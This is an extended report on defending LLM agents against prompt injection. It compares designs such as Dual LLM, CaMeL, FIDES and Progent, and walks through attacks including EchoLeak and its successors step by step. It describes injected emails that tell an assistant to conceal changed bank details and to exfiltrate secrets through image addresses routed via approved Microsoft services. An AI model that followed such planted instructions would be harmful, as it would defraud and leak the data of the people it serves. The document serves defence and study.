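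*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework published in August 2026, traces this weakness to models' implicit trust in the output of whatever came before them. Developers generally don't train models to question whether the sender of a prompt has the authority to give it. Anthropic notes that a separate reader can protect the main agent if it returns structured facts instead of raw text. This setup becomes a weakness if the main agent trusts those facts more than it would have trusted the original email.

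*DelegateGuard* (2026) distinguishes several ways delegated authority can exceed its intended limits. An agent may gain an outbound data channel that its subtask doesn't need, create a helper with broader access than its own, or keep a working token after the user cancels the task.

To prevent the second of these, each agent in a chain should be able to pass on only permissions that it holds itself:

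P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …

P₀ is what the person granted, and each later P is what the next agent receives. With this rule, the email reader can't create a payment agent, but it doesn't need to because the company has already provided one.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also requires cryptographic records that trace every agent's authority back to a human grant. This would stop an invoice from starting a payment that no person had requested. In the running example, however, the clerk did ask for the supplier's invoice to be paid, so the trace leads to a genuine grant. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the check on each action needs two records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the information came from. The second would show that the new account number came from an email.

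Chains also make it harder to stop an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "orphaned instances" for helpers that keep running after their supervisor has stopped. If the clerk cancels the task, the cancellation has to reach the payment agent before it pays, so a permission check at the start isn't enough.

### What people notice when they approve actions

Many of these rules send difficult cases to a person. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

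In a controlled study, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

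The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. Still, the gap is very large, and people added little to the classifier. Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants independent confirmation that it resists injection. He doubts that any classifier could catch a project whose instructions tell the agent to download a normal-looking package that secretly steals data.

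Frequent approval prompts also lead people to grant permanent permissions. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

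Asking users for permission less often is therefore a security measure as well as a convenience. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the process sandbox described earlier cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, which would reduce 50 prompts in a session to eight. Anthropic hasn't reported whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, but the decline within sessions in the later study suggests that they might.

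People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were surely about the plan's quality rather than its safety. But a developer can judge a plan against what they wanted, which is much harder with a single command in the middle of a long task.

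Human review is best reserved for actions that are costly, hard to reverse or outside the original request. For the accounts assistant, these include paying a new account, sending contracts to a new address and agreeing to a subscription. A payment to a registered account that matches its purchase order needs no review. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect and its destination, not just the name of the service. Ordinary software, not the model, should produce this display, because the fraudster's note told the model to omit the bank change from its summary. The clerk should see the new account number beside the registered one, and then phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

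### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026 as joint advice from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), illustrates the danger of excessive privilege with a procurement agent that has broad access to finance, email and contracts. The company reviews the agent's permissions only at launch, and other agents come to trust whatever it does. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent, which delays detection.

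The agencies' advice on privileges covers the agent's whole working life:

- Give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a register of approved agents, and refuse access to any that aren't on it.
- Limit permissions to the resources, operations and time that the task needs, and replace permanent passwords with credentials that expire when the job ends.
- Issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use, and check every request against current policy instead of relying on an earlier approval.
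- Forbid agents to change their own privileges, or to delegate without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what.
- Let designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, never the agent itself.

Most of this is already established practice for human staff and ordinary software, which makes it easier to adopt. Some of it offers only limited protection against prompt injection. A cryptographic proof of identity shows which agent sent a request, but a deceived agent can supply the same proof. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, but this adds little protection if the agents all run the same model and read the same misleading text.

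The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out the accounts assistant, which reads contracts and moves money, along with many agents that companies already use. A company that uses such an agent anyway can still follow the advice to check every request. But to stop the fraudulent payment, the check must cover where the account number came from as well as the identity of the agent and the clerk.

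## Can an agent be designed so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions?

To check where an account number came from, software has to track it from the email to the payment. This is very hard in an ordinary agent loop, because the clerk's request, the invoice and the purchase order all end up in one context, and any of them may have influenced the next tool call. Since 2023, researchers have designed agents that keep these texts apart. A hostile email can still fool a model in such an agent, but conventional software limits which tool calls the email can affect.

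### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives text from outside. The quarantined model processes the outside text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores each result under a name such as `$VAR1`.

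Suppose the clerk asks for a summary of the latest supplier email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then issues a command to summarise `$VAR1`. The controller pastes the email into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the output as `$VAR2`. On a final command from the privileged model, the controller shows `$VAR2` to the clerk. The privileged model has handled only the variable names, and the fraudster's order to send the contracts has reached the quarantined model, which can't send anything.

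For this to work, the quarantined model's free text must never reach the privileged model, because that text may repeat an injection. Willison allows an exception for answers the controller can check, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. The design also treats everything the user types as trusted, so a clerk who pastes in a hostile paragraph defeats it. The clerk also still reads what the quarantined model writes, and an injection could use that output to persuade the clerk to paste scrambled text containing private data into the attacker's web page.

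### The integrity rule

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, relate designs like this one to Biba's integrity model of 1977. Every program, piece of data and action has an integrity level. When an agent reads data, its own level falls to that of the data if the data's level is lower:

I(agent) ← min( I(agent), I(data) )

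The agent may then authorise an action only if

I(agent) ≥ I(action)

With two levels, an agent that has read untrusted data may not authorise a trusted action. After the agent has read such data, only a trusted channel, such as the clerk's explicit confirmation, can permit the action.

In the ordinary agent loop, this rule would stop the accounts assistant from paying anyone once it had opened an invoice. Willison's design follows the rule and still allows payments. The model that authorises them never reads an invoice, so its level never falls.

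Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, apply a similar principle to six designs. The principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it limits untrusted text | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, but the agent can't react to them either |
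| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a false answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles outside text only by name | Put a false value behind a name |
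| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program, which software then runs on the untrusted data | Put a false value into the program |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Influence the step that came before the deletion |

Context minimisation guards mainly against hostile users, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The chatbot turns the customer's message into a database query, and the software deletes the message before the model writes its reply.

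All six patterns restrict what the agent can do by design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they look for useful agents that don't need to handle arbitrary tasks. Much of the later disagreement is about how many valuable tasks this excludes.

### CaMeL pays an invoice

When the privileged model handles a value only by name, a false value can go unnoticed, which is a serious weakness if the value is an account number. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) recounts that a Google DeepMind paper pointed out this flaw in his design. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but an injection in the notes can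 make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then uses that address without seeing it.

The paper's solution, CaMeL, combines the two models with a program whose data the software can trace. The accounts assistant would handle the clerk's request to pay the paper supplier's March invoice like this:

1. The privileged model reads the clerk's request, but no email, and writes a program in a restricted version of the Python language:

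```
email   = find_email(supplier="Paper Supplier", subject="March invoice")
invoice = ask_quarantined("Extract the amount and account number", email)
order   = get_order(supplier="Paper Supplier", month="March")
if invoice.amount == order.amount:
    pay(account=invoice.account, amount=order.amount)
```

2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the text came from an outside sender.
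3. The quarantined model extracts the amount and the account number in a fixed format. The interpreter records that both values came from the email.
4. The interpreter fetches the purchase order from the company's files and compares the amounts.
5. Before it runs `pay`, the interpreter checks the company's policy, which requires the account number to come from the supplier register or the clerk. This number came from the email, so the interpreter refuses the payment or asks the clerk.

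The instruction to send the contracts fails even without a policy to block it, because no line of the program searches for contracts or sends mail, and the quarantined model can't add one.

The policy would also block a genuine invoice, since its account number comes from an email too. A better program would look up the account in the register and use the email only for the amount. The right supplier would then be paid even if the email named a different account. How well CaMeL works therefore depends on the program and the available tools as well as the policy.

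CaMeL calls its records "capabilities", using the word more loosely than Hardy did. They can also specify who may read a value, so a policy can stop the assistant from sending a contract to somebody who isn't entitled to see it. The quarantined model's task is simpler than the privileged model's, so it can be small enough to run on the user's own computer, which keeps the emails from the provider of the larger model.

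The main test of these designs is AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and general office work, and 629 test cases with planted attacks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. A company that pays suppliers might well accept the extra token use, but it also has to write the policies, keep them up to date and answer requests for approval. Willison quotes CaMeL's developers, who give this work as one reason prompt injection isn't fully solved.

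Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL also needs tools whose purpose is clear from the call. Software can apply a rule to `pay(account, amount)`, but a rule about a mouse click at a certain point on the screen means little. CaMeL is therefore hard to apply to agents that operate graphical interfaces, where attacks on current models succeed most often.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data by trust and secrecy, carries the labels through every computation and blocks forbidden flows. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names CaMeL and FIDES as systems that apply this idea to Willison's two-model design.

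FIDES comes from Microsoft. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label i, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a set R of people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

( worse of i₁ and i₂ , R₁ ∩ R₂ )

Suppose the clerk, the finance director and the supplier may read a contract, while the clerk, the director and an auditor may read a price comparison. Only the clerk and the director may then read an email that draws on both. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a context influenced a model's output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything in the context.

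Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against two policies:

- An action with consequences, such as a payment, requires a trusted label on the call and all its arguments.
- Data may go to a recipient only if the recipient is in its set of permitted readers.

The readers' policy doesn't stop the fraudulent payment, because an injection can still determine which action the assistant takes. With the integrity policy alone, the assistant could still send a contract to an outsider, but only if trusted text led it to. The software could then treat the disclosure as intended.

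If the planning model read the invoice directly, its context would become untrusted and it could no longer pay. To avoid this, FIDES stores any result that would worsen the context's label and gives the model only a name for it. The purchase order comes from the company's own files, so the planning model can read it in full, whereas Willison's privileged model would have received only a name for it.

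Sometimes the planning model has to learn something from the invoice. FIDES then passes the question to a quarantined model, restricts the answer to a set format, and records that format in the answer's label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a policy might let it affect a payment while refusing free text from the same email. The email can make the answer false but can't fit an account number into it. This limit applies to each answer separately, and 27 yes-or-no answers can encode any eight-digit account number, so a careful policy would also limit how many a task can use.

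With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Some attacks succeeded with the policy checks switched off, so hiding text behind names isn't enough. When Costa and colleagues enforced the same policies on FIDES and on a simple agent, FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. When no policies applied, FIDES's extra mechanisms lowered task completion by 6.3%.

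### Rules for each tool call

Developers have to rebuild an agent to use CaMeL or FIDES. Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, can be added to an existing agent as a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. It checks the name and arguments of every call against a list of rules. A policy for the March invoice might look like this, in simplified notation:

```
forbid pay           when not (account in registered_accounts)
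allow  search_email  when sender == "Paper Supplier"
allow  read_order    when supplier == "Paper Supplier"
allow  pay           when payee == "Paper Supplier" and amount <= 5000
```

Progent applies the `forbid` rules before the `allow` rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. The fraudster's account isn't in the register, so Progent blocks the payment. The policy has no rule for searching contracts or sending email, so Progent blocks those calls too. After blocking a call, Progent can end the run, ask the user or return an error message so the agent can try something else.

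A company can write permanent rules by hand, such as the first line. A language model writes the other rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted. It then proposes changes as the agent learns more. For example, after the agent reads the purchase order, the model might propose lowering the payment limit from £5,000 to the £1,840 on the order.

These changes could give the attacker a way in, since the fraudulent invoice might persuade the model to add a rule that allows outgoing email. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that decides whether logical statements hold, to compare the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, Progent applies the change automatically only when

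A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Lowering the payment limit passes this test. Allowing outgoing email permits calls that the old policy blocked, so it needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, whatever the model proposes.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without a notable loss of completed tasks, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. These figures mostly reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the rules, because Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. They don't measure the guarantee about shrinking permissions. The AgentDojo rate was 2.5% when the first policy was frozen, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so such a reviewer would face far fewer questions than one who approves every tool call.

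| Design | Successful attacks on AgentDojo | Reported cost | Can developers add it to an existing agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | None of the kind it was designed to stop | 77% of tasks solved against 84%, with about 2.8 times the tokens | No |
| FIDES | None, with suitable policies | 6.3% fewer tasks completed before any policy applies | No |
| Progent | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | Little loss of completed tasks with GPT-4o | Yes |

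The researchers used different models and settings, so the results in the table can't be used to rank the designs. Progent is the easiest to adopt, but its rules check only a call's arguments, not where they came from. If the policy lets the assistant pay any registered supplier, Progent can't detect whether the choice of supplier came from the clerk or from an email. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that use only calls the task needs, such as a web page that leads a shopping agent to prefer one seller, and attacks that only distort the agent's written answer.

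### An attacker who knows the rules

Narisetty and colleagues warn that the headline results for these designs come from attacks that predate the defences. The twelve defences that failed in 2025 had also looked strong against fixed attacks. A system-level defence should be harder to beat, because the attacker has to either do harm using permitted calls or subvert a check that isn't a language model. But this expectation is based on the design and needs testing.

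In June 2026, researchers at LaunchSafe tested Progent. The company builds its own security tools on the same principle, but the researchers had no part in developing Progent. They took eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo categories and ran each task three times, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write the policies. For the adaptive attack, they wrote a single template that presented the harmful action as a necessary, already authorised step, hoping that the model would add it to the policy.

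| Category | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack was weak. Wording that made the action look routine to the policy's author may also have made the agent less likely to carry it out. Progent could not improve the results on the office tasks, because the small model did not follow the injections even without it. Excluding those tasks raises the three averages to about 39%, 6% and 4%. Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks optimised by computer against the model's internals, or attacks that use only permitted calls.

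They also found a much larger loss of performance than Progent's developers had. Under the standard attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A weak model probably writes worse policies, so the loss may be smaller with a better one. Still, a company shouldn't assume that its policy-writing model will barely affect performance just because GPT-4o did well.

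Shi and colleagues had already run adaptive attacks on the policy-writing model with GPT-4o, and between 0.5% and 4.2% of them succeeded. It is encouraging that the two sets of results agree, but they cover only one defence, and no attacker had nearly the resources of those who broke the twelve earlier defences.

### Leaks through the choice of branch

Even when every check works, information can escape through the path a program takes. Suppose a supplier emails a question about delivery terms, and the clerk asks the assistant to compare it with the contract and reply either "confirmed" or "not confirmed". The quarantined model receives both the email and the contract. A hidden instruction in the email tells it to answer yes if the contract expires before June. The program then sends the fixed reply that matches the model's answer. Neither reply contains text from the contract, so both pass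 the checks, but the sender learns whether the contract expires before June.

Computer scientists call this an implicit flow, because the secret affects the program's choice of branch without being copied into the message. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved that a simplified agent with CaMeL-style tags leaks this way. That agent's tags follow data but not decisions, as in CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which also records the conditions that led to each value. Dongol leaves analysis of this mode to future work.

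CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks, one through an indirect dependency between values and one through an error that the attacker could trigger. Costa and colleagues accept implicit flows in FIDES as a compromise, because ruling them out entirely would mean forbidding nearly every externally visible tool call after the agent had read anything secret. The assistant could then hardly answer a supplier.

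A program reveals little in one yes-or-no reply, but it could reveal much more by answering the same sender a hundred times. A company should therefore look at the number of replies as well as their content.

### Who writes the labels and the rules?

The checks depend on accurate labels. If the clerk copies a paragraph from the fraudster's email into the request, the software treats it as the clerk's own words. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so untrusted data passes as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Labels are even harder to maintain for data that the agent stores and reads again weeks later.

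Policies are also easy to get wrong. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, examine the rule that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo's payment tool. Roughly, the recipient must come from the user's request and must be allowed to see all the payment details. If a user writes "please pay the bill from this company" and the account number is on the bill, the rule blocks a payment that the user wants. But the same rule doesn't restrict where the amount comes from. If the user asks the agent to pay a friend back for flowers, the agent may look up the price on the web, and a hostile page can then inflate the amount.

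Christodorescu and colleagues point out that follow-up requests make the policy even harder to write. After the assistant has read a supplier's email, the clerk may ask for something that needs different permissions. Clearing the context before working out the new policy is safe, but it also removes what the assistant has just read.

Having a model write the policy saves labour but gives attackers a new target. Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent for showing raw tool results to the model that updates its rules, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that hostile results may loosen those rules. This criticism is strongest when software approves every expansion of what the rules allow. If a person has to approve, the solver prevents a silent change. The protection then depends on that person noticing the danger, which most testers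 in Anthropic's study of permission prompts failed to do. Progent would ask much less often, which might help.

### When the plan has to change

CaMeL's program is safe partly because no email can change it, but some tasks require a change of plan. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that must fetch last week's sales from a billing service, which replies that the address has moved. The agent needs to read the new documentation and try again, but with a fixed plan it would repeat the failed call. A coding agent that has to repair failing tests can't draft a detailed plan at the start, because each repair may reveal a different fault.

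A planner could write branches for likely errors in advance, but it can't cover them all. An attacker who controls the error message may also be able to choose which branch runs.

AgentDojo hardly tests this ability. According to Xiang and colleagues, only six of its 97 tasks need a new plan or a changed policy. An agent that failed all six could still solve 94% of the tasks, so high scores are weak evidence that fixed plans would be enough in an ordinary office.

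They propose letting agents replan and using a language model to judge some of the changes, while strictly limiting that model's inputs and the decisions it can make. In the billing example, the judge would receive a structured record of the old address, the proposed address, the source of the change and the user's task, and would output only whether the change fits the task. It would not receive the documentation page, where an attacker could have hidden instructions.

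Two further proposals are meant to keep the judgement narrow. In the first, a model could state each instruction it intends to follow, and software could trace it to its source. The software could then block instructions from outside, ask the user about them or send a structured summary to the judge. In the second, a model could write a small checking program before the agent reads a page. For an invoice, the program might take the amount only from the "total" field and reject anything that isn't a number.

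*Architecting Secure AI Agents* is a position paper, so it offers no measurements of how well this works. An attacker could still influence the judge through the record, for instance by choosing a convincing name for a malicious address. Xiang and colleagues concede that using a model as the judge rules out a complete guarantee. They compare the agent to a human assistant, who sometimes falls for a clever fraud but ignores absurd instructions from strangers. They aim to make simple attacks fail and serious ones require substantial resources.

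Willison is stricter and calls a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security. The right view depends on the task. Paying an invoice takes the same few steps every month, so a company gains little by letting the plan change and could lose money. An agent that repairs software, however, has to react to what it finds. Most such agents now let the same model read hostile text and choose the next action, and a judge that sees only structured records would probably be better.

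### Withdrawing tools at the first untrusted read

A simpler way to apply the integrity rule is for the software to remove the tools an attacker could misuse as soon as the agent opens anything untrusted. In November 2026, Dongol proved how much protection this gives against leaks. Claude Code helped write the proofs, which run to about 31,600 lines, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked them.

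Dongol first had to define a leak, since a useful assistant discloses some information on purpose. The definition compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if

leaks(real agent) ⊆ leaks(reference agent)

Suppose the company lets its assistant send the delivery calendar to any supplier who asks. An injection that makes the assistant send the calendar reveals nothing that an honest request wouldn't. But if it also makes the assistant include a bank password in the reply, that is a new leak, because no email could make the reference agent send the password.

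The theorem concerns a "fence", a monitor that withdraws every tool an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back. With such a fence, every plan is relatively secure, however gullible the model is. The guarantee has several conditions:

- The agent must fix its plan before it reads anything untrusted, so agents that choose each step as they go are excluded.
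- Each injection may trigger only a single tool call, and the moments at which the model obeys can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing. If the plan's steps don't depend on secrets, a version of the theorem covers timing too.
- Tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker, are excluded, as are groups of agents.

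The theorem also covers only leaks, so it does not rule out a fraudulent payment that reveals no secret. A fence that withdrew the payment tool would stop that payment too.

The assistant must lose its email tool by the time untrusted text enters its context. If it reads the fraudster's email, opens a contract and only then loses the tool, an injected call can send the contract before the tool is withdrawn. Withdrawing the tool after the email but before the contract is still too late to protect anything already in the assistant's memory.

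Dongol's results also bear on how a clerk should approve actions. If the clerk approves "the next email", an injected call can use up that approval by sending a private message first, and the monitor then blocks the planned reply. Approving the exact recipient and text prevents this, although someone who can observe the timing may still learn whether a private value matches the approved text.

A monitor that refused every call would also pass Dongol's test, so a company has to check separately that its agent can still do its job. With the payment tool blocked, the accounts assistant could read the March invoice but not pay it. Dongol offers a variant for agents that handle one request after another, in which the software restores the tools only in a fresh session, after emptying the model's context. The assistant could extract the amount in one session and pay in the next, when the fraudster's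 words are no longer in its context. The stored amount would still have come from the email, so the payment software would have to compare it with the purchase order and take the account number from the register.

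## How must the data that an agent reads and remembers be managed?

Clearing an agent's context removes a fraudster's words only until the agent reads them again. In its next session, the accounts assistant searches the same mailbox and files, and it may also load notes it wrote in the previous session. The company therefore has to manage what the mailbox, files and notes contain and track who could have added that content.

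### How an index can lose access rights

A company's documents won't all fit in one context, so agents search for the relevant ones, which engineers call retrieval. In a common design, software first builds an index. It splits each document into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, here a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole passage. When the clerk asks a question, the software converts the question q in the same way and compares it with each passage d:

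similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

A score closer to 1 means the software estimates that the query and the passage are closer in meaning. The software copies the best matches, perhaps ten passages, into the context, and the model answers from those.

The index is a second copy of the documents, and it may not keep their access rules. Suppose an administrator builds it with an account that can read everything. Only the personnel department can open the original salary file, but its passages are now in the same index as the holiday calendar. If the search considers only similarity, any clerk who asks what the finance director earns will get an answer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists missing access control and stale indexes among the weaknesses of such systems, and notes that private data can leak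 this way even if the model is safe.

The remedy is to check rights when somebody asks. If R(d) is the set of people who may read passage d, then for a user u the software searches only

{ d : u ∈ R(d) }

This check has to happen before the passages reach the model, because an instruction to keep salaries secret is only a model-level defence. It should also happen before the software picks the best ten passages. Otherwise forbidden passages could take all ten places and leave out a permitted one that answers the question.

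The software can store a copy of R(d) in the index, which is fast but goes out of date. If the index refreshes every Sunday, an employee who leaves the personnel department on Monday can search the salaries for six more days. Checking every passage with the file system gives current rights but takes longer. A reasonable compromise is to filter with the stored copy and then check the few best matches with the file system. This second check also catches documents deleted since the last refresh.

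These checks enforce whatever access rights the company has set, including mistaken ones. If someone accidentally shares the salary file with the whole company, few people may notice if they have to know which folder to open, but an agent can find the file for anyone who asks.

### EchoLeak: an outside email among internal files

Correct access rights protect a document from the wrong reader, but they don't prevent an outsider's text from influencing what an agent does with documents its user may read. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security reported such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how it worked:

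1. The attacker emails an employee. The hidden purpose is to instruct Copilot, but the text reads like a request to the employee and never mentions an AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question. The search returns part of the email along with internal files, and all of it enters one context.
3. The email tells the reader to take the most sensitive information in the context and add it to the web address of an image. It also says not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons.
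4. Copilot puts the image in its answer. Microsoft's filter removes outside links and images in the usual notation, but misses a variant that gives the address on a separate line.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. It may load images only from approved addresses, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service that is on the list and fetches any address it receives. The secret arrives at the attacker's server as part of the address.

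The employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, which is why researchers call this a zero-click attack.

The attacker can't choose the employee's question, so the email has to match many possible questions. Aim's researchers wrote one long email with sections presented as guides to staff induction, leave of absence and other common topics, and repeated the instructions in each. They also found that adding stray characters to a text can move it a long way in an index. With one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity score between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the score for the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". An attacker who knew which embedding model a company used could therefore spread copies of an instruction across the index. Aim didn't know which model Copilot used, and its attack didn't require that knowledge.

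Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published the details, and knew of no customers who had been attacked. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. Microsoft's patches also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations.

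Only that last option addresses the mixing of outside and internal text, but it makes the assistant less useful. Reddy and Gujral also suggest putting tags around outside text, which is a form of spotlighting. Adaptive attackers have beaten spotlighting, so ordinary software would have to act on the tags as well as the model.

### The leaks that followed

EchoLeak wasn't the first leak of this type, although it may have been the first that required no click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in the same product from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found, as invisible characters, in a link for the user to click. Since EchoLeak, researchers have found several more:

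| Attack | Product | What the victim does | How the data leaves | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asks an ordinary question | Image address, through Teams | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research, connected to Gmail | Starts a research task | The agent visits the attacker's address | August 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Clicks a link to Copilot | Image address, through Bing | By June 2026 |
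| ReLeak (three attacks) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asks an ordinary question | Image address, link to a saved file, or code | September to November 2026 |

*SearchLeak* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes a link that carried the attacker's instructions inside a search address. Copilot followed them and searched everything the victim had permission to read. Microsoft's software disabled images in Copilot's answers only once an answer was complete, but the browser loaded each image as soon as it appeared. The image request went through Bing, which was on the list of approved addresses and would fetch an image from anywhere. Bing was already on the list that Ravia had published a year earlier, when the attackers used Teams in the same way.

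Simonovich announced the three newest attacks in *ReLeak* (2026) on 3 December. They come from the team that found EchoLeak, now part of the network security company Cato Networks. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft fixed the vulnerabilities on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. In one of the three attacks, data got out of a sandbox that was documented as blocking outgoing traffic.

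Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the Cato team's verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato has an interest in saying so because it sells protection against such attacks, but the record supports the claim. Microsoft has repeatedly blocked routes for stealing data, yet Copilot still processes outside text and private files in the same context. Because Copilot is a hosted service, Microsoft can at least fix it for all customers at once.

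### Recording where data came from

Software can restrict the influence of outside text only if it can identify which text came from outside. The best time to record the source is when the text arrives. When the fraudster's invoice comes in, the mail server can determine which system delivered it and whether that system was authorised to send mail for the supplier's domain. A useful provenance label would store these facts with the text, along with who may read the text and who could have altered it.

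Narisetty and colleagues expect real deployments to fail at this step, because somebody has to decide which email headers, passages of text and other agents to trust. They found that none of the systems they surveyed specified this trust well enough. Suppose a colleague forwards the fraudulent invoice to the clerk and writes "please pay this" at the top. The message now comes from inside the company, but a stranger still wrote everything below the first line. Unless the software can reliably separate the two parts, it should treat the whole message as untrusted.

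Copies of the data must also keep its label. An information-flow system such as FIDES carries labels through a task. But the assistant may save a summary of the invoice as a file, and next month's index may include that file as an internal document. The file and its index entry both need the invoice's label. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call for research on this problem because retrieval systems tend to lose provenance at the search step.

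Some labels will still go missing. Suppose the clerk saves the invoice in a folder of supplier records, using a program that drops the label. If the software treats unlabelled data as trusted, as FIDES does in its deployed form, the fraudster's account number now satisfies a policy that requires a trusted source, and the payment goes through with no sign of a problem. If the software treats unlabelled data as untrusted, it blocks the payment or asks the clerk. This will sometimes interrupt legitimate payments, but people will notice and can repair the label. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same approach to permissions in 1975, calling it fail-safe defaults.

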